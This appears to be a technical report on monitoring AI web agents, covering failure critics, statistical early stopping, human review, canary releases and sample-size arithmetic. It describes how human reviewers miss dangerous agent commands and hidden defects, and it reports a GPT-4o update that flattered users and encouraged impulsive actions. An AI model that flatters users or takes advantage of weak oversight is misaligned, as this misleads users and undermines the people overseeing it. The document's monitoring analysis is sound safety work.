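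In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a small model that predicts failure during a run. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but for two of the three agents tested, its confidence differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 25 and 36 percentage points. A standard correction reduced the gaps to 14 and 15 points, which could still put many runs on the wrong side of a threshold. An operator can check calibration by grouping finished runs by score and counting the failures in each group, and should repeat the check for each new version because a change in the failure rate can make the calibration worse.

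Calibration also doesn't limit the share of successful runs that the operator stops. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give an extreme example. Scaled up to 20,000 runs, it looks like this:

| Estimated chance of success | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19,800 | 99 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |

Even though the estimates are perfectly calibrated, an operator who stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success will stop 99 of the 199 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%. To promise to stop no more than 5% of successful runs, the operator has to set the threshold another way.

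### Checking after every step

The more often a monitor checks a run, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of flagging a good run, 40% of good runs will be flagged at some point. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in a related problem, detecting changes in systems that evaluate language models. A conventional test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 67% and 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed. A test designed for repeated checking did so in 3%.

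E-valuator applies a test of this kind to agents. It starts with a verifier that scores the run after every step, *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and asks how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

*M*<sub>t</sub> = *P*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>t</sub> | run fails) / *P*(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>t</sub> | run succeeds)

*M* starts at 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the verifier calls each step either good or poor, independently of the other steps. It calls 60% of steps poor in failed runs and 20% in successful ones. Each poor step then multiplies *M* by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each good step multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5:

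| Step | Verdict | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | poor | 3 |
| 2 | poor | 9 |
| 3 | good | 4.5 |
| 4 | poor | 13.5 |
| 5 | poor | 40.5 |

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the operator raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the alarm comes at step 5.

This works because *M* has no tendency to rise in successful runs. One step multiplies it by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average. Now imagine freezing *M* in each successful run when it first reaches 20. The average of *M* over all successful runs is still 1. Since *M* is never negative, no more than 5% of those runs can have reached 20, or they alone would push the average above 1. This is Ville's inequality, which for successful runs gives

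*P*(*M*<sub>t</sub> ≥ 1/α at any step *t*) ≤ α

The bound holds no matter when or how often anyone checks the value, as *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes. This also makes such tests useful for comparing versions of an agent while results are still arriving.

### Calibrating E-valuator

The guarantee for 1/α requires the exact probabilities, which no operator has. E-valuator therefore estimates *M* from past runs and sets the threshold from data:

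1. Collect finished runs with their verifier scores and checked outcomes, and divide them at random into two halves.
2. With the first half, fit a simple classifier for each step that estimates the probability of success, *g*<sub>t</sub>, from the scores so far.
3. Calculate *M*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *g*<sub>t</sub>)/*g*<sub>t</sub> × π/(1 − π), where π is the overall success rate.
4. Replay the successful runs in the second half, note the highest *M* that each one reached, and set the threshold near the top of that list.

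A run triggers an alarm if its highest *M* exceeds the threshold, so step 4 already allows for repeated checking, even if the estimates of *M* are poor. Because the set of runs may be unrepresentative by chance, the procedure guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α only with probability 1 − δ. The operator chooses α and δ. The second half must contain at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, or 59 when α and δ are both 5%. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

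Failures may be harder to collect. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, 130 runs in the first half contain only about 13 failures to learn from. The past runs must also resemble the new ones, so an operator should recalibrate after changing the agent or after an important site is redesigned.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and questions, with three agents. None of the tests involved operating websites. A few hundred labelled runs were enough to keep false alarms within the chosen limit. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the results with a limit of 40% were:

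| Method | False-alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, with a threshold set as in step 4 | 12% | 36% |
| Verifier's score, uncorrected | 60% | 84% |

Controlling false alarms doesn't ensure that stopping is worthwhile. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so the number of tokens per correct answer fell by only about 2%.

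A single fixed threshold on the verifier's score, calibrated on past successes, may work as well as E-valuator. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. On mathematics problems, the strictest version of the fixed threshold caught about as many failures as the calibrated E-valuator, and did so earlier, after about half of the solution. The version of E-valuator that relied on 1/α exceeded its limit in some tests with one of the two models.

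One of their calibration rules, which is easy to apply by hand, is to choose the most sensitive threshold for which (false alarms + 1) / (successful runs + 1) is no more than the limit. With 99 past successes and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, though any one calibration set may give a higher rate.

### What early stopping saved

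The best evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of stopping a run comes from coding agents. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor an agent by reading the task and the agent's last eight steps, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents, compared with 10.0% to 12.0% for a rule based only on the number of steps.

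The 20.4% saving came from an agent that solved 66.6% of its tasks. The monitor stopped 30.5% of the agent's failing runs, and 76% of the alarms were right. The false alarms would have reduced the success rate to about 63%. With a limit of 25%, the monitor saved 49% of tokens, but the success rate would have fallen to about 51%.

*StopLoss*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), uses an ensemble of somewhat larger models that read the last three steps, first at step 5 and then at every third step. The researchers measured the cost per retained success, which is all spending, including the monitor, divided by the number of successful runs that the monitor allowed to finish. They set the thresholds to stop about 5% of successful runs:

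| Benchmark | Agent's model | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Cost per retained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

Both GPT-5.6 Luna rows use the same threshold, but the share of successes lost was 1.0% on one benchmark and 27.8% on the other. Liang and colleagues suggest that the longer runs on SWE-bench Pro gave the monitor more chances to raise an alarm, and that the scores of successful runs may have shifted too. A web operator that calibrated a monitor on simple returns and then used it for travel bookings could have the same problem.

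In the third row, the monitor stopped about 40 successful runs and only 30 failing ones. The cost per retained success still fell by 24%, because the measure counts a lost success only as wasted computation. This sets *L* far too low when stopping a run means a customer never gets a refund.

The monitor's own price matters as well. Let *g* be the share of the original cost that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original cost, and *r* the share of successes lost. Then the cost per retained success falls only if

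*g* > *m* + *r*

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study when it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It avoided 16% of the original cost, but monitoring added 45% and 4% of the successes were lost, so the cost per retained success rose by 35%.

### When intervention makes an agent worse

Instead of ending a run, an operator can use an alarm to correct the agent. Vasudev and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with their critic. One undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and the other added a warning to the agent's context. They tested each with and without the correction for calibration, which makes four variants:

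| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |

The critic never improved the results on HotpotQA, and even its best variant lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by about 26 percentage points. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, every variant lowered every agent's success rate. The clearest gain was in ALFWorld, the household simulation, where the agent nearly always failed even without the critic.

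An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. If *p* is now the agent's overall failure rate, *r* the share of failures rescued and *d* the share of successes disrupted, the success rate changes by

*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

Intervention helps only when the agent's failure rate *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the fraction of failures the critic rescues and *d* is the fraction of successes it disrupts. In a 50-task ALFWorld pilot, the critic rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention helped. For an agent that fails only 10% of the time, the rescue rate would have to be more than nine times the disruption rate for intervention to help.

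Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was on its way to a correct answer. After a single reversal, it often abandoned that answer and began searching unnecessarily, which set off more alarms. Better prediction would have helped only a little. On HotpotQA, a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, though an operator can't submit two returns and choose between them.

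These were simple interventions, and newer agents may respond better to correction. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. That is too small for a reliable agent, because an agent that fails 10% of the time would produce only about five failures in 50 tasks from which to estimate *r*.

### Pausing and asking a person

An operator can respond to an alarm in several ways, and a false alarm costs much less with some than with others:

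| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Best used when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for an automatic check | seconds | the next click is hard to undo |
| Ask a person | delay and attention | the check can't settle the question |
| Restart | a second run, perhaps a duplicate order | the agent has changed nothing on the site |
| Stop | the customer's task | failure is nearly certain, or continuing could do serious harm |

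If a pause before "Submit return" causes 0.5 units of loss and would prevent the 16 units of loss from earlier, the threshold is 0.5/16.5, or about 3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always asking for approval before irreversible actions and generally not before reversible ones.

The 3% threshold assumes that the person asked will notice the mistake, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

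Anthropic published these results to support a product change. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong returns, asking would save an average of 2.2 units instead of 16, and the threshold would rise from 3% to about 19%.

People also miss errors when they watch web agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent whose users can inspect and correct its work. When participants used it to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. A redesigned display helped people find errors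 faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. Each study had only 12 participants.

Reviewers may need better evidence more than they need more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed its hidden defects. For the kettle refund, instead of a long log and an "Approve" button, the operator could show the reviewer the customer's request next to the item, order number and refund amount from the page.

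### The cost of false alarms to reviewers

At three minutes each, reviewing the 170 alarms in the first example would take eight and a half hours, more than half of it spent on runs that were going well. Asking for help less often can make an agent more pleasant to use. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a browser extension that asks only when a model predicts that the user would want to step in. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version that let them confirm or intervene at any step, but this preliminary study measured satisfaction, not whether people caught more mistakes.

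The amount of review also depends on how well a system identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person and the other 29.6%. Reviewer accuracy matters too. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in businesses, calculates that if reviewers were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average share of cases needing review would rise by 23 percentage points. No policy that still let the agent handle some cases could then exceed 77.5% reliability.

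*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators test their reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether people catch them. A test return with the toaster selected would work, as long as the software blocks the submission whatever the reviewer decides.

### Restarting a run

Restarting gives the customer another chance, but its value depends on what the new run can reuse. Wang and colleagues restarted stopped coding runs in two ways. A cold restart began from nothing. The other method, RestartSmart, also began a fresh run, but offered the agent the code changes from the stopped run, which it could inspect, use or ignore. For the agent that originally solved 66.6% of its tasks, the results were:

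| False-alarm limit | Restart | Tasks solved | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | cold | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| 10% | with earlier changes | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| 25% | cold | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| 25% | with earlier changes | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Most of the difference came from false alarms. At the 25% limit, cold restarts failed on 27.5% of the tasks that the agent would have solved if left alone, compared with 8.8% for restarts that could reuse the agent's changes. So restarting can make up for many false alarms, but here it used more tokens than stopping had saved.

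A web agent could similarly pass the address of the order page or the shop's returns policy to its next attempt. But it can't discard earlier changes as easily as a coding agent, so the new run should first check the cart and any open returns.

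## How are canary thresholds set for ordinary software and for model releases?

Stopping a failing run helps one customer, but if the agent's new version is at fault, more runs will fail until the operator withdraws it. A canary release limits the harm by sending only a small share of traffic to the new version at first. Software teams automated the comparison between the canary and a control group years ago, and operators of web agents can borrow much of their method, though some of its assumptions don't hold for these agents.

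### An automated analysis from start to finish

Google's Canary Analysis Service, which by 2018 was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day, is still a good model of how such systems work. A separate rollout tool installs the new version on part of a service and requests an evaluation. The request lists the processes in the canary and control groups and the period to compare. The analysis service fetches the same measurements for both groups and applies a statistical test to each pair, for example to check whether the canary crashes significantly more often. It returns a pass or fail, and any failed check fails the whole evaluation. The rollout tool then widens the release, withdraws it or alerts a person.

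The service also learns which tests tend to fail during ordinary releases and ignores those failures. This prevents many false alarms, but if a team keeps retrying a bad release, the service eventually treats the fault as normal.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for engineers, explains why the canary should receive only a small share of traffic. If a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives 5% of the traffic, it adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. An engineer who watches only the overall rate could easily miss that, so the monitoring has to report each version separately. The chapter also advises against replacing the old version completely and comparing the results before and after, because after a Monday release, for example, engineers would be comparing weekday traffic with weekend traffic.

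Assigning each customer to one version of a web agent is safer than assigning each run separately. Suppose the canary returns a toaster instead of a kettle, and the current version handles the customer's next request, to undo the mistake. If that second run fails, the failure counts against the current version, even though the canary made the original mistake.

The chapter recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users notice. Processor use is a poor choice for many services because it can rise without harming anyone. A release can start with a very small stage that checks only for obvious problems, such as crashes, followed by a larger stage that checks noisier metrics. If a metric covers a longer period than the canary, such as errors per hour for a 30-minute canary, the result will include errors from before the canary began.

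*Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, presents Kayenta as an open-source tool from Google and Netflix for judging canaries. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta classifies each metric as "pass", "high" or "low", and the canary's score is the percentage of metrics that pass. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with three one-hour runs, each with at least 50 data points per metric. The canary fails immediately if any run scores below the lower of two thresholds, and the last run must reach the higher one.

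A canary can pass on a percentage score even if it fails the most important metric. Suppose the kettle agent's new version passes nine checks on speed, cost and errors but fails the tenth, on completed returns. It scores 90%, so an operator with a 90% pass threshold would promote it. Under the rule in Google's service, that one failure would block the release.

### Meta's health checks

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change entering the company's production systems. A change first runs in a pre-production environment that receives a copy of real traffic. It next goes to a few machines or a small region, then to the rest in phases. After each phase, the system waits for a set period, runs its checks, and decides whether the rollout can continue. If a check fails, most production pipelines restore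 the previous version, and some pause and call an engineer.

Each check combines a metric, a threshold and a rule for when to apply it. The engineer who writes a check asks for "request error rate", say, and the system fills in which machines have the change and which form the control group. The same check can therefore serve a 1% canary or a whole region. But not every check makes sense everywhere:

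| Situation | What the check's author can do |
|---|---|
| Pre-production traffic is too sparse | run the check only in production |
| The canary slice is too small for a reliable result | skip the check until a later phase |
| Many machines still run the old version | compare with those machines |
| The service has only one machine | compare with an earlier period |

Thresholds can be static or comparative. A hypothetical static threshold requires a service to keep its processor and memory use below 90% and its error rate below 1% in every phase. KL and colleagues find static limits useful for gross faults in stable metrics. For slow-building problems and metrics that vary with traffic, they prefer comparisons with a control group, because daily and weekly cycles affect both groups. A threshold can also allow some fraction of measurements to fall outside the limit, and whoever writes it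 can specify what happens if data are missing.

False alarms were the main burden of running these checks. Each one paused or reversed a deployment, lengthened the queue behind it and left more of the company's systems partly updated. Engineers also spent time investigating alarms that taught them nothing, and after enough of these they stopped investigating or asked to delete the check. Some false alarms came from thresholds that were too tight, some from canaries that were too small, and some from faults in other teams' services. Checks that had once worked well also went out of date as services changed.

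Meta responded by measuring precision and recall for each check. Every day, software compares the checks' results with what happened afterwards, using engineers' judgments and indirect evidence, such as whether a team tried the same change again after a rollback. Engineers can replay a revised check on 30 days of minute-by-minute data, including known incidents, to see how many faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

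Over a year, the false-positive rate across the company fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. Because they reviewed failures, the rate is probably the share of failed checks that were wrong, rather than the false-alarm rate per run used so far. KL and colleagues give no recall figures for that year, so some of the improvement may have come from looser checks that also missed more faults.

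*Gandalf* (2020), which describes Microsoft's system for judging rollouts in its Azure cloud, reports 92.4% precision and 100% recall for one class of rollouts, and 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall for another. The 100% means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage in Azure Compute, and smaller faults may still have passed.

The operator of a web agent can copy Meta's replay test even without past incidents. The operator takes old runs of a single version and randomly splits the customers into a mock canary group and a control group. Both groups used the same version, so any rollback the rule would have triggered is a false alarm.

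Meta's experience also suggests that operators should choose default thresholds carefully. Most teams never changed the defaults, so improving them did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks. Meta is testing a machine-learning model that recommends thresholds, but only on about 5% of services, and engineers don't yet see its recommendations in their usual tools.

### Fixed and relative limits

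Many release tools use fixed limits because these are easy to configure. *Deployment & Monitoring*, T-Systems' guide to a platform for AI agents, gives an example canary that starts with 10% of traffic and gains 25 percentage points every 15 minutes. Promotion requires a success rate of 95%. The platform rolls back if success falls below 90%, errors exceed 5%, or the slowest 5% of responses take more than 5 seconds. The guide also recommends comparing versions, but the limits in this example don't use a control group.

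Suppose the kettle agent normally succeeds in 95% of its runs. One operator uses T-Systems' fixed limit of 90%. Another rolls back if the canary is more than 3 percentage points below the control group. In these invented cases, the samples are large enough to ignore chance:

| Situation | Control | Canary | Fixed limit | Relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 95% | 95% | continue | continue |
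| A shop with 10% of the runs goes offline | 85.5% | 85.5% | roll back | continue |
| The new version is worse | 95% | 91% | continue | roll back |
| The supplier's model gets worse for both | 85% | 85% | roll back | continue |

When the shop goes offline, a tenth of the runs fail on either version, and the success rate drops to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. The fixed limit triggers a rollback, but restoring the old version won't help because it can't reach the shop either. The relative limit correctly leaves the new version in place. In the third row, the relative limit catches a 4-point fall that the fixed one would allow.

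An operator still needs a fixed limit because, as Google warns, the canary and the control group can get worse together. A bad canary can even make the control group worse. If the new version clicks so fast that a shop blocks the operator's network addresses, the old version's runs will fail too, and the gap between the two may stay small. A relative limit can also miss a series of small declines. If four releases in a row each lower the success rate by 2 points, none exceeds the 3-point limit, but the rate has fallen from 95% to 87%.

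A large gap between the old and new versions is a reason to roll back. If both versions fall below a fixed floor, the operator should pause the rollout and look for the cause, which may not be the new version.

The fixed limit also depends heavily on how the operator measures success. With the Universal Verifier's error rates on the outside annotators' runs, an agent that actually succeeds 95% of the time would score about 66%, below the 90% needed to avoid a rollback. The relative limit needs adjusting too, since a measured gap of 3 points would correspond to a real gap of about 4.9 points.

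### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

Model releases are harder to judge than most software releases because the results can get worse without any component breaking. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose companies had replaced the model in a working application, 45% said either that performance had dropped and the application needed rework, or that the company had gone back to the old model.

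For such changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the common practice of giving the new version 5% to 10% of the traffic and watching latency, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. But user feedback can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

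OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the launch, offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good and real users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

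Another weakness of the user test was that it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used for a new reward in the update's training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on such a test, and running it for longer might not have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

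The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. OpenAI began the rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. It has since said it will block a launch over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. In September 2026 it withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

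### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic's September 2025 *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that serve Claude rather than in a new model. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

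Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and deployed changes to small canary groups first, but none of these revealed the problem in time. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users complained, but the bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

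The routing bug shows how small a fault can look in an average. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the overall success rate would at first have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. But some users were affected repeatedly, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

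In a similar case in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a decline in the company's coding agent to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It also made an efficiency change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, but instead deleted it at every later turn. Finally, it added an instruction for the model to keep its messages short.

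Automated tests, code reviews and use by Anthropic's own staff did not stop the deletion bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a 15-minute canary would have included few, if any. The instruction about short messages passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only when engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations.

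| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | about 29 April | 5 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 16 September on Anthropic's own platforms | 30–42 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: discarded words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
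| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: short messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

OpenAI took about a day to restore the old model after deciding to. In the other cases, most of the time went into noticing the problem and finding its cause. None of the three accounts mentions a preset threshold that triggered a reversal, and user complaints played a large part in all three cases. But companies write post-mortems about the faults that get through, so these cases can't show how often canaries stop a bad release. After the 2026 case, Anthropic promised longer observation periods and more gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable.

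### What is different about web agents

Meta's default checks cover crashes, errors, and processor and memory use. A version of the kettle agent that returns the toaster more often could pass all of them, so the operator needs a metric for completed tasks, audited on both versions.

Outcomes can also arrive after the release decision. Under T-Systems' example rule, a successful canary reaches all traffic in about an hour, whereas a refund may take a week or two. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. For the kettle agent, that could mean keeping the canary small until the order page shows the return, and continuing to track refunds after promotion. The operator should also give both versions' runs the same time to produce complaints. Comparing today's canary runs with last week's control runs will make the canary seem better simply because its customers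 have had less time to complain.

Customers' requests to a web agent vary far more than requests to a typical web service. Suppose travel bookings make up 5% of an agent's runs, and a new version's success rate on them falls from 90% to 50%. The overall rate drops by 2 points, which is within the 3-point limit. Google notes that a representative sample requires more traffic when requests are varied, and separate results for each type of task require even more.

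Websites can also change during the comparison, and a redesign may break only the version whose prompt describes the old page. The gap between versions is then real, but a small correction to that prompt might close it. Grouping failures by site would show that they are concentrated on the redesigned site, before the operator decides that one version is generally worse.

Changes by the model supplier are harder to trace. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, reported a possible problem with one of the company's models but gave no cause. If the canary and the control group both used that model, a relative limit would probably not trigger. If only the canary used it, the operator might reject a good version because of a temporary fault. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on model canaries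 when the data is shifting in this way.

Some agents also change themselves by saving new instructions or memories as they work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises against allowing this during a canary, because the version under test would no longer be the one that passed the earlier checks. It says splitting live traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that submits returns needs further safeguards, since restoring the old version doesn't cancel a return the new one has already submitted.

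## How many runs does a web-agent canary need?

With few runs, it works badly to roll back a canary whenever its success rate is more than 3 points below the control group's. Suppose two versions of the kettle agent both succeed in 80% of runs, and each makes 500 runs. The canary will still fall more than 3 points behind by chance about 12% of the time. If the new version really is 3 points worse, the rule will miss it about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to be smaller than the true gap as larger.

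Agents produce this noise even on identical tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. Nobody had repeated the runs, so the lead could have been luck. In a live canary, the two versions also get different requests, which adds noise.

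### Detecting a fall from 80% to 77%

The operator first has to choose the smallest fall worth detecting, here from 80% to 77%. It also chooses a significance level and a power. A two-sided 5% level means that 5% of harmless versions will look significantly better or worse than the old one. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real 3-point fall four times out of five. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, gives a standard formula for comparing two success rates. In its two-sided form, the number of runs in each group is

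*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variance of single runs. For the kettle agent,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

A one-sided test, which looks only for falls, replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 2,310 runs per group. The size of the fall matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 290 runs per group, and detecting a fall to 79% would take about 25,600.

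If the canary gets only 5% of the traffic, there are 19 control runs for every canary run, so the control group's variance counts for much less:

*n*<sub>canary</sub> = 7.84 × (0.1771 + 0.1600/19) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,620

A smaller canary exposes fewer customers to the new version but takes longer. An operator with 1,000 runs a day could finish a test with equal groups in six days. A 5% canary would receive 50 runs a day and take more than a month.

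These figures assume that the operator knows which runs succeeded. An imperfect verifier shrinks the measured gap, as shown earlier, and the required number of runs grows with the square of the shrinkage. The last three rows below use the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on the outside annotators' runs:

| Verifier | Measured fall | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.0% to 77.0% | 2,940 |
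| Passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures | 76.0% to 73.9% | 6,670 |
| Universal Verifier | 56.8% to 55.0% | 11,500 |
| WebJudge | 78.4% to 77.0% | 13,100 |
| WebVoyager | 82.4% to 81.6% | 32,800 |

Even these numbers are too low if the operator is unsure of the verifier's error rates, or if the rates differ between versions.

### Why "no significant fall" doesn't justify promotion

A small canary will rarely show a statistically significant fall, even if the new version is worse. Before promoting the new version, the operator needs evidence that any fall is smaller than a set margin, the largest fall it will accept. A test for this is called a non-inferiority test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses such tests for metrics that a product change must not harm.

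The simplest way to apply a margin is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate, which is the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies above −3 points, the canary has passed. Four invented results show how the two questions come apart:

| Runs per group | Control | Canary | Interval for the change, in points | Significant fall? | 3-point fall ruled out? |
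|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 77% | −8.1 to +2.1 | no | no |
| 3,000 | 80% | 76% | −6.1 to −1.9 | yes | no |
| 6,000 | 80% | 79.5% | −1.9 to +0.9 | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 80% | 78.5% | −2.3 to −0.7 | yes | yes |

The first row shows no significant fall, yet the new version could be 8 points worse. In the last row, the new version is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin, so whether to release it is a policy choice. Spotify's rule would block it, because it also requires that no metric has fallen significantly.

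If both versions really succeed 80% of the time, ruling out a fall of 3 points (the margin) with 80% power takes about 2,790 runs per group, about as many as detecting one. If the new version is 1 point worse, it is only 2 points from the margin, and the test needs about 6,390 runs per group. If it is 1 point better, about 1,540 are enough. The operator should set the margin before the canary starts, based on how a fall would affect customers. At 1,000 runs a day, a 3-point margin allows up to 30 more failed runs a day.

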